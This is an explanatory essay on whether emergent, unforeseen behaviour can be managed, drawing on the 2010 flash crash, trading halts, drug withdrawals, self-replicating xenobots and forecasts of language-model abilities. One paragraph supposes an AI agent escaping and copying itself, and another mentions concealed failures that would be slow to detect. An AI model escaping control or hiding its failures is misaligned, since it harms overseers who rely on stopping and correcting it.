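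The trouble began with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started a computer program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, which were worth over $4 billion. Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010) quotes the report's description of the program. It aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, and took no account of price or time. In symbols,

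s = 0.09 × V,

where V is the number of contracts that all traders exchanged in the previous minute and s is the number the program tried to sell in the next. If traders had exchanged 50,000 contracts, for example, the program would try to sell 4,500. The rule is sensible as long as high volume means that there are plenty of buyers.

That afternoon it did not. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, and they soon began to sell as well. The trade publication FOW gives the timings in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-Mini fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold shares to match, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts,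 about 49% of all trading, but mostly with one another, so they ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

All of this trading counted as volume. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the selling program responded to rising volume by sending more sell orders. At nine per cent of volume, these 27,000 contracts could have added more than 2,400 to the program's next target, even though the trading supplied almost no lasting buyers.

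No single program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. *The flash crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by getting ahead of slower traders. Bart Chilton, a member of the CFTC, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Nobody had specified or foreseen how the programs would behave together, although each firm had specified what its own would do.

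At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built it to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CFTC explained that a pause lets new orders arrive and restores some balance between buyers and sellers. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply.

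CME Group was defending its own system, and one afternoon is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. But *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes the official report, which also treats the episode as a demonstration that a pause can help by giving people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. This is the best evidence here that people can limit harm without predicting the behaviour behind it. The exchange had to recognise that prices might move uncontrollably for some reason and decide in advance what would happen if they did, but it did not have to foresee a program that sold 9% of volume.

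### How the new halts performed on 24 August 2015

Regulators soon introduced a similar safeguard for shares. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, trading pauses for individual shares began as a trial in June 2010, and the SEC approved a more elaborate system, "Limit Up-Limit Down", on 31 May 2012.

Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe the system in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. It sets a reference price for each share, based on the share's average price over the last five minutes, and allows trading only within a band around that price. For larger shares the band is normally 5% either way, so a share with a reference price of $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $47.50 for more than 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for at least five minutes. In 2015 the bands were twice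 as wide during the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices usually move more.

On Monday 24 August 2015, markets around the world were falling. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-Mini had already dropped by 5%, the most the rules allowed at that hour, before American share trading opened. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded like a share. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders profit by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they need to know what the basket is worth to do this.

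Many of them could not find out, because safeguards against a collapse kept nearly half of the shares in the funds' baskets from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. ETF prices dropped sharply and set off the newer safeguards, and there were 1,278 trading halts that day. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of them were in ETFs. Gerig and Murphy count 302 of 1,569 ETFs as having paused, so each of those 302 stopped more than three times on average.

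Of the 926 funds that Gerig and Murphy studied closely, 231 paused, and 180 of those first paused within the first 15 minutes, despite the wider bands. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than those that moved with it least, possibly because investors who want to get out of American shares quickly sell those funds. A fund's size and its usual price swings did not predict whether it would pause. These patterns help to explain the pauses, but the researchers found them afterwards, and they do not show that anyone could have named the affected funds the day before.

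The halts stopped trading when prices moved too far, as their designers had specified, and the market settled later that week. But according to the investor site Hedge Fund Alpha, the designers had mainly been thinking of trouble in a single share and had not necessarily expected hundreds of pauses at once. Although the halts were introduced to control emergent behaviour, they contributed to new emergent behaviour, because delaying trading in one place removed information that traders needed elsewhere.

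Another round of repairs followed. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) describes how exchanges made their procedures more consistent. Later rules kept the price bands in force throughout the trading day and standardised how trading restarts, as the fund company Global X explains. It is less clear whether Limit Up-Limit Down was better than the simpler pauses it replaced. An SEC staff study comparing the two found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. Pauses became rarer in larger securities and more frequent in smaller ones.

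The market example therefore supports a modest version of the claim. Regulators could stop a sudden fall they had not foreseen and learn from it, but they were surprised again after five years of preparation.

### Medicines after approval

Drug regulation uses a slower form of the same method. Trials can miss a rare side effect just as a hundred test conversations can miss a rare lie. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people has about an 82% chance of missing it. Regulators approve drugs despite this, then collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers and look for illnesses that turn up unusually often. They can then add a warning or have the drug withdrawn.

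Such reports work best for rare and distinctive harms, and less well when a drug makes a common illness more common, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack may not suspect a painkiller. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a long trial found that patients on the drug had heart attacks and strokes about twice as often as patients on a placebo. Merck had run the trial to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. If an AI model gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of users, the problem might similarly escape notice because each bad answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

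### From familiar to manageable

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied familiar systems that people had failed to manage, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anybody can step in.

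Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply. Perrow also warned that each added safety device makes a system more complex, which fits what the halts did in August 2015. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped because it loosened the coupling long enough for buyers to return.

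Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers on high-reliability organisations pointed to complex, tightly coupled systems that had run safely for long periods. They studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. The crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger.

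This evidence refutes the idea that such systems must fail often, but it does not refute Perrow. If a system has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, it has about a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74) and about a 63% chance of at least one within a century. Decades of safety are therefore compatible with an eventual accident, and whether to keep the system depends heavily on how bad that accident would be. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep and improve air travel and chemical plants.

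Aircraft carrier crews also had a long history of smaller accidents to learn from. They repeated the same tasks thousands of times and lost many aircraft while working out how to do them safely. Where management has worked, people have usually had repeated failures small enough to survive, noticed each one in time to act, and had a working means of stopping it. On 6 May 2010 anyone could see prices falling, the pause took effect within seconds, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades. Merck could stop selling rofecoxib at once, but it took years to establish the harm. In August 2015 people detected the problem quickly and each halt worked on its own, but regulators had not yet seen smaller failures in which hundreds of halts interacted.

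A chatbot on its developer's servers can meet all of these conditions, since many users will see its mistakes and report them. Present-day xenobots stop by themselves, as their makers point out. But concealed failures would take longer to detect, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop others from running it. If the first serious failure is irreversible, people won't be able to learn from a series of smaller ones first.

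Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some limits of this kind. They exclude military AI from their analysis and accept that even an obscure user's failure might be catastrophic if an AI agent escaped and copied itself. They consider this risk speculative, and rely on human control and stronger defences in the systems such an agent might attack. They also say that regulation would be harder if AI spread too fast for regulators to act in time. When they wrote, they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential work, and they recommended continuing to measure its speed. If organisations give AI agents important tasks faster than they discover the agents' faults, the comparison with aircraft carriers and trading halts becomes much weaker.

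## What xenobots and later biobots did that nobody designed

Both sides of this argument can cite xenobots, because they did something their makers had not planned and nothing bad came of it. But the experiments were small, and the makers designed much of what the first xenobots did.

### How the first xenobots got from a simulation into a dish

Researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University built the first xenobots. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, describe how they gave an evolutionary algorithm a goal, such as travelling as far as possible, and two kinds of block to build with. Passive blocks stood for skin, and contractile blocks stood for heart muscle. The work then went through five steps:

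1. The algorithm searched for bodies that ended up as far as possible from their starting point after ten simulated seconds. The team ran this search 100 times from different random starts and took the best body from each run.
2. The team disturbed the timing of the muscle in these bodies and favoured those that still moved well.
3. They discarded bodies that they could not build or did not want. Living cells close up small gaps, so a notch had to be at least a tenth of a millimetre wide. No body could be more than half muscle, because muscle uses a lot of energy and the team wanted to leave room for other tissues.
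4. They placed future heart tissue between two layers of future skin, all from frog embryos, and let the layers heal together for an hour. Then they carved the lump into shape with forceps and a very fine electrode.
5. They filmed the living result, compared it with the simulation, and turned the differences into constraints on the next search.

The second step was there because the team could not dictate when each living muscle cell would contract. In the simulation, every muscle block contracted and expanded twice a second, which one can write as

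aᵢ(t) = sin(4πt + φᵢ),

where aᵢ is the state of block i, t is the time in seconds, and φᵢ moves that block's beat earlier or later. The team set each φᵢ at random, and in the robustness test they added further random shifts, typically of about a tenth of a second. A body that moved well only when its muscles fired in a precise order would do badly.

The team had learned this from a failed first attempt, in which they simulated bodies on dry land and let the algorithm fine-tune the timing. The simulated bodies bounded powerfully and were off the ground for 47% of each cycle on average, but the living xenobots never left the bottom of the dish. For the second attempt, the team simulated water and drag and made the timing random, and the simulated bodies then touched the ground 93% of the time.

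To test the improved method, the researchers built six xenobots to the most robust design. They suppressed the growth of cilia, tiny beating hairs that normally cover the skin of a frog embryo, so that only the heart muscle could move the body. Kriegman told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, that the pulsing tissue pushed off the floor of the dish. The team filmed 27 ten-minute runs, four for each of three xenobots and five for each of the other three. The xenobots travelled in the direction the simulation had predicted, and a match this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (P < 0.01). Both the real and the simulated xenobots covered much less distance when turned upside down, which suggests that their shape was responsible for the movement.

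So the makers could predict a behaviour they had selected for, but only after a failed attempt. The 27 runs also came from six copies of a single design, so they are weak evidence about how well other designs would transfer.

### What the search had not selected for

The score in this search rewarded distance and nothing else. Kriegman and colleagues also report several behaviours that no score had rewarded:

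| What the xenobots did | Did the simulated bodies do it? | Was it also unpredicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed loose particles into heaps | Yes | No, the simulation could have warned the makers |
| Collided, stuck together and circled each other before separating | Yes | No, the simulation predicted it |
| Contracted their heart cells in time with one another | No, the model treated the timing as noise | Yes, as far as the model is concerned |
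| Closed cuts in their own bodies | The team reports it only for living xenobots | Probably not, since assembly relied on tissue healing |

Collisions are enough to explain the heaps, since a body moving around a dish of particles will bump into them and push some together. Nobody designed this behaviour, but anyone who ran the simulation with particles in it would have predicted it.

The heart cells are the clearest case of a behaviour that the model missed. The makers had prepared for muscle cells that contracted at random, but the living cells coordinated their contractions, which happened to help the xenobots move. The gap was more in the model than in biology, because heart cells also beat together in a heart. Another gap, between dry land and water, had ruined the first set of designs.

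Researchers can also turn an undesigned feature into a designed one. Some of the simulated bodies evolved a hole through the middle, which reduced drag. The team noticed that such a hole could serve as a pouch, so they ran a new search that required a pouch and looked for bodies that carried an object as far as possible. The resulting bodies carried objects in simulation. The team also built a living body with a hole, but gave it no muscle.

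### How xenobots came to replicate

In January 2020 the makers suggested that engineers might one day equip biobots to reproduce, perhaps by borrowing the way some flatworms split in two. In November 2020 members of the team published a short discussion of the ethics of biobots. They listed among their reasons for limited concern that current xenobots could not reproduce and lived for less than 14 days, but added that anyone who introduced biobots into the environment would have to consider their potential to reproduce.

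The next xenobots were simpler because they had no heart muscle and nobody had to carve them. Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021) recounts that in March 2021 the researchers described small clumps of skin stem cells that formed spheres on their own and swam using their cilia.

Groups of these spheres also pushed artificial particles into heaps. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) replaced the particles with loose frog stem cells. They put 12 xenobots, each made of about 3,000 cells, in a 6-centimetre-wide dish with about 60,000 loose cells and left them for 20 hours. They kept the dish still and switched off the camera lights, whose heat stirred the water.

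The xenobots swam around and pushed some of the loose cells into heaps. Joshua Bongard, the computer scientist who co-led the work, compared them to bulldozers in Science Friday's *self reproducing xenobots*. The cells in each heap stuck together, and a heap of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into a new ciliated sphere that swam like its parents. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish and gave them more loose cells. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, at any concentration of loose cells, so the parents' movement caused the offspring to form.

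The replication soon died out. In four of five trials the spheres produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation was smaller than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim. Tripling the density of loose cells hardly increased the size of the offspring.

The team therefore went back to an evolutionary algorithm, this time to find a better shape for the parents. It scored each shape by

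f = g + s/p,

where g is the number of generations that simulated xenobots of that shape produced, s is the size of the largest heap in the last round, and p is the size a heap needs in order to become a xenobot. A shape that managed two generations and then built a heap half the necessary size would score 2.5. The fraction lets the algorithm favour near misses over complete failures.

The best shape the team could build was a C, which caught loose cells in its mouth. In three trials, C-shaped parents led to two, three and four generations. The researchers stopped the first of these trials early because the xenobots had caught a fungal infection that hampered their movement. The comparison with five trials of spherical parents was small, though the difference was statistically significant. The public radio station WEMU (2021) reported that the offspring went back to being spheres instead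 of inheriting the shape the researchers had carved by hand. But the first offspring were larger than those of spherical parents, and across all eight trials, lines that began with larger offspring lasted more generations.

Nobody had selected the spheres for replication or altered their genes, so the first replication was undesigned. Only the longer replication of the C-shaped parents was designed, by an algorithm that scored shapes on how long replication lasted. News reports that describe AI-designed robots learning to reproduce can easily merge the two. The makers also disagree about what they made. *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, gives definitions from all four of them. Kriegman treats "xenobot" as another name for a reconfigurable organism, while the biologist Michael Levin means a proto-organism that frog cells form by default, which would mean the makers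 mostly supplied the circumstances.

It is less clear how unexpected the replication was. In a statement from the University of Vermont (2021), Levin said there was no hint of it in the frog genome, and the university described the team as stunned. Yet the researchers knew that xenobots push small things into heaps, and that loose frog stem cells stick together and grow into swimming spheres. Anyone who combined those two facts could have guessed the result, and the researchers presumably had something like it in mind when they replaced the particles with cells. They had not published the idea by November 2020, about eight months before the journal received their paper on replication.

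As far as anyone has reported, the November 2020 statement about reproduction was true of the muscle-driven xenobots it mainly concerned, but it was a poor guide to what the next build would do in a dish with different contents. The spheres of March 2021 could probably have replicated too if anybody had given them loose cells, so the ability probably existed for a while before anyone detected it. The makers could more safely have written that nobody had yet seen xenobots reproduce under the conditions tried.

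### Anthrobots

Frog embryos are unusually adaptable, so the replication might have been peculiar to frogs or to embryos. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) investigated a related question, whether adult human cells could also build themselves into moving bodies. They called these bodies anthrobots.

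Each anthrobot begins as a single cell from the lining of an adult's airways. In a thick gel, the cell multiplies into a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside, where they cannot propel it. After 14 days the researchers dissolved the gel and moved the balls into a thin liquid. They expected this to make the cells rearrange and bring the cilia to the outside, which happened within a week. The researchers therefore intended and predicted that the anthrobots would swim, although no one shaped the individual bodies.

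The researchers did not choose whether or how each anthrobot would swim. Of 2,281 anthrobots, about half never moved in three weeks, even though most of these had cilia. The team filmed around 200 of the others for five hours, cut the recordings into 30-second stretches, and had a computer sort the stretches by how straight and how circular the paths were. Four kinds of movement emerged: circles, straight lines, curves, and a disorderly mixture. An anthrobot circling in one stretch had a 92% chance of still circling in the next.

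How an anthrobot moved turned out to depend on its body. Those that stayed still tended to be small, smooth and evenly covered with cilia, which probably pushed equally in every direction and so cancelled out. In a sample of about 30 moving anthrobots, around 85% of those that travelled in straight lines had one body type, and 88% of those that travelled in circles had another, with the cilia gathered more to one side. Someone who looks at a new anthrobot under a microscope can now make a fair guess at how it will swim. As with the gliders that Bedau counted in random grids, this prediction became possible only after researchers had watched many cases.

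One behaviour did surprise the team. When they placed anthrobots on scratched sheets of human nerve cells, the anthrobots crossed the scratches and caused the gaps to close. In the body, airway cells stay in place and play no part in repairing nerves. The researchers were deliberately looking for surprising behaviour, and their open-ended search found this one soon after they created the conditions for it. The experiment took place in a dish and does not show that anthrobots could repair an injured nerve in a person.

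Other engineers want biobots to behave more predictably. *AggreBots* treats control over how biobots move as vital if they are to do what people want, and describes an attempt to gain that control by joining pieces of ciliated tissue in chosen arrangements.

### Neurobots

Xenobots and anthrobots have no nerve cells. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues added nerve cells to frog-cell biobots and called the result neurobots (*Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, 2026).

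A piece of tissue cut from an early frog embryo curls into a bowl and closes into a ball within about half an hour. To make "neurobots", researchers placed clumps of future nerve cells inside the tissue before it closed. They took these cells from about 50 other embryos and kept them separated for three hours, which is enough to turn them into nerve cells. For comparison, they also made "sham" neurobots by implanting cells that they had put back together within 30 minutes, too soon for the change to happen.

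The cells implanted in the neurobots grew into nerve cells, sent out branches to one another and towards the surface, and showed electrical activity. The researchers had intended the neurobots to have nerve cells, but they did not specify the wiring, and no two neurobots were wired the same way. Part of that variation came from building them by hand.

The effect on movement was modest. Over 30 minutes, neurobots did not travel significantly further or faster on average than biobots without nerve cells. They were idle less often: 6 of 48 ordinary biobots never moved, compared with 1 of 47 neurobots. The researchers also measured the complexity of each path by breaking it down into regular cycles and counting the distinct ones, so that a steady circle scored 1 and loops within loops scored higher. The neurobots scored higher on average (P = 0.039), but the shams' scores had also risen somewhat,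 though not significantly. Fotowat and colleagues conclude that at least part of the increase was not due to nerve signals. They also found no significant link between the amount of nerve growth and the complexity of a neurobot's path.

They then gave a drug to 16 neurobots and 16 ordinary biobots, which have no nerve cells. The drug causes seizures in animals by blocking a receptor that normally quiets nerve cells. They had expected any effect to come from the nerve cells, but 14 of the 16 ordinary biobots moved in simpler patterns, while most of the neurobots moved in more complex ones. The difference between the groups suggests that nerve cells do influence movement. The researchers tentatively attribute the ordinary biobots' reaction to mucus-producing cells in the skin that carry the same kind of receptor.

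The neurobots' gene activity was more surprising. Cells copy a gene into RNA when they use it, so the team measured RNA in all three kinds of biobot. Thousands of genes were more active in the neurobots. These predictably included genes for building nerve cells, but one of the largest groups of related genes was for vision, including genes for several of the light-sensitive proteins in a frog's eye.

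This finding does not show that neurobots can see. In Technology Networks' *Researchers Create Cell “Neurobots” With Functional Nervous Systems*, Levin says the team still has to confirm it in proteins and work out which cells are involved. He thinks people might be able to steer neurobots with light if some kind of visual system is developing, but the team still has to test whether they respond to light. The finding is also less strange than it sounds, because in frogs, as in people, the retina grows out of the embryonic brain.

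Leonid Moroz, a neuroscientist at the University of Florida who studies comb jelly nervous systems and was not involved in the work, told The Scientist that the result surprised him too. He called the approach "a good Pandora's box", meaning that it raises many new questions about how cells organise themselves, not that it releases something dangerous.

The vision genes are a better example of undetected behaviour than anything the xenobots did. The researchers could have filmed neurobots for months without learning that these genes were active. They found out by measuring all the RNA, including that of genes they had no reason to investigate.

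### Why none of this did any harm

The worst event in the replication experiments was the fungal infection, which harmed the xenobots. They depended on the researchers, who kept them between rounds in salt water containing an antibiotic and changed the water regularly. In a pond, they would be exposed to fungi and bacteria without that protection.

The ciliated xenobots lived for 10 to 14 days on the yolk in their cells, then ran out of energy and fell apart. Neurobots live for 9 or 10 days, but anthrobots live for 45 to 60, so not all biobots are this short-lived.

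The supply of loose cells limited replication even more tightly. Each dish needed cells from about 30 embryos, and the process stopped if nobody supplied them. No real swarm has doubled in every round without weakening, but one that did would fill about 1,000 dishes by the tenth round, and someone would have to take apart about 30,000 frog embryos to stock them. "It's very hard, actually, to get the system to keep reproducing," Kriegman said in the statement from the University of Vermont.

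According to the same statement, the xenobots were confined to a laboratory and easy to destroy, and ethics experts at the federal, state and institutional levels had reviewed them. The replication paper records that Tufts University's animal-care committee approved the use of animals. An animal-care review mainly covers how researchers treat the frogs, and whether any rule covers what a xenobot might later do is a separate question.

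Bongard said that xenobots "are not what keep me awake at night", and named the next pandemic, pollution and climate change as the real risks. He was defending his own research, and something much less dangerous than a pandemic can still need watching, but the figures for the 2021 xenobots support his view. He also argued that people have a moral duty to learn how to control and stop replication, and that xenobots are an ideal system to learn on. This is reasonable as long as xenobots remain as easy to stop as they were in 2021.

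The makers of xenobots had not foreseen replication when they chose frog cells, but the limits on xenobots still worked because frog cells come with a small store of energy and no way to refill it. The ethics discussion of November 2020 had also recommended making small changes in a highly controlled setting and monitoring them closely to limit unforeseen outcomes. The replication experiment followed that pattern. The researchers changed what was in the dish, watched what happened, and noticed the new behaviour almost as soon as it appeared.

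Kriegman and colleagues would like to relax some of these limits. In 2020 they noted that xenobots have a naturally limited life unless they undergo "specific metabolic engineering", and they used C-shaped parents to try to make replication last longer. They also hope that automatic design could eventually let replicators build copies from simpler materials than whole living cells, and could control how fast the replicators copy themselves and how far they spread. A biobot that could feed itself and find its own building material would no longer stop when people stopped supplying it, so its makers would have to build in limits to replace those that frog cells had provided.

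## How far an AI model's behaviour can be predicted before release

Developers can forecast a new language model's average error on text quite accurately before they train it. Overseers usually want to know something more specific, such as whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack or how often it will give dangerous advice once millions of people use it. Researchers have tried to forecast both, with more success for behaviour that somebody had already thought to measure.

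### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. In a typical one, every model below a certain size did no better than guessing, and models above it did much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² arithmetic operations scored no better than chance, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many scored well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores would not have predicted this improvement.

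When scores stay flat as models grow, even a model's own developers can misjudge why. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training goal might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, and the version with 540 billion weights beat chance. Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though. On 14 other tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

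In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) |
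|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, raising p from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the share of tasks it gets entirely right from about 11% to 90%. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with p = 0.50 has about a 91% chance of failing all 100 tasks on a 100-task test and would seem to have no ability at all.

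Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

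Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. His paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed jumps in ability are mirages but explicitly not ruling out real ones in language models.

Later researchers found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. That probability can rise by any small amount, but it began to improve only once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU and a test of common sense. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models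 that differed only in their random starting weights. The models' results on addition fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous scale.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. The review does not establish which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works.

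### Why a smooth curve may not help an overseer

Even if every jump in performance were an artefact of scoring, researchers would have to choose a task, write questions with known answers, and test models of several sizes to see the smooth curve underneath. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for arithmetic because other researchers had already noticed the jump in arithmetic. Nobody has a curve for a task that nobody has thought to test, such as predicting reoffending before Ganguli and colleagues tried it. Wei and colleagues say that we probably do not know all the tasks that language models can do when given a few examples.

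Even an overseer who is watching the right ability has to know how many steps the dangerous task involves. A seemingly small improvement in a model's success rate per step, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises its chance of getting every step of a 100-step task right from about 0.00003 to 0.37. Real tasks are messier, since a model may notice and correct a mistake, or one mistake may lead to others. The overseer therefore can't infer much about danger from the per-step curve without a good account of the task.

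### Forecasting a named ability

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They relied on the discovery that fine-tuning a small model on practice examples makes the ability show up earlier, in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. Their method went as follows:

1. They took several versions of a small model, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each on different numbers of practice examples.
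2. For each number of examples, D, they estimated the loss at which the models began to beat chance, E.
3. They fitted a curve, E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are numbers chosen to match the results.
4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a future model should have the ability without any fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to models with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then discarded their strongest small models to see how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the computing the ability required, though one of the mathematics predictions failed between two that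 succeeded. On the other two tests, they needed about half.

A fourfold lead is useful, but it would not have covered the gap between the largest GPT-3 and the version with 13 billion weights. The largest took about 13 times as much computing to train, by Wei and colleagues' figures. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with that of OpenAI, which predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in computing, but for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree. Snell's team also made one real forecast, that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but they could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion.

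Results since then have been mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. Performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 method that can forecast results at up to about twenty times the computing, but it predicts loss on a new body of text, which is easier to forecast than success at a task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments but often departs from them in realistic conditions. One reason is that later training can bring out very different abilities in models trained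 with similar amounts of computing.

Chance also limits how well a model's abilities can be predicted. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting weights. Larger models are more likely to succeed. A forecast based on size alone can therefore give only the probability that the next model will have the ability.

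A developer may be able to do better by watching a particular model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random start, and tracked their ability to continue a repeated pattern. A model with this ability that has seen "A" followed by "B" predicts "B" after the next "A". The models had to form an internal component that reads the previous word before they could do this. When this component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), and typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

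Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which looking back at the previous word was useful in itself. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability, while a stricter rule that also required other parts of the mechanism raised none. The study is a single-author preprint on very small models, and Howe limits the claim to named abilities with known precursors, so the method can't be used for an ability whose mechanism is unknown.

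### Steady averages and missed forecasts

Progress looks steadier across many tests than on any one. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, and the best model's score has risen fairly steadily since 2024. An index smooths out individual jumps for the same reason that the average loss does. A government can use the index to estimate roughly how fast AI is improving, but two models with the same score may differ in the ability that worries the government.

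People who forecast particular results have a poorer record. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It had already found in 2025 that both groups underestimated progress on three tests, including MMLU. Panel members also disagree widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems in a very hard programming test by 2030, well above the median forecast.

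Expertise in the subject does not seem to solve the problem of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts about AI and other dangers that 169 people had made in 2022. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that an earlier survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had expected somewhat higher test scores than AI achieved. Regulators therefore cannot correct forecasts by always assuming that progress will be faster than experts predict.

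Some current forecasts can soon be checked. METR measures AI models by the longest software task they can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time the task takes a human. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a panel's predictions for the longest task that any model will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours that models had reached at the time of the survey.

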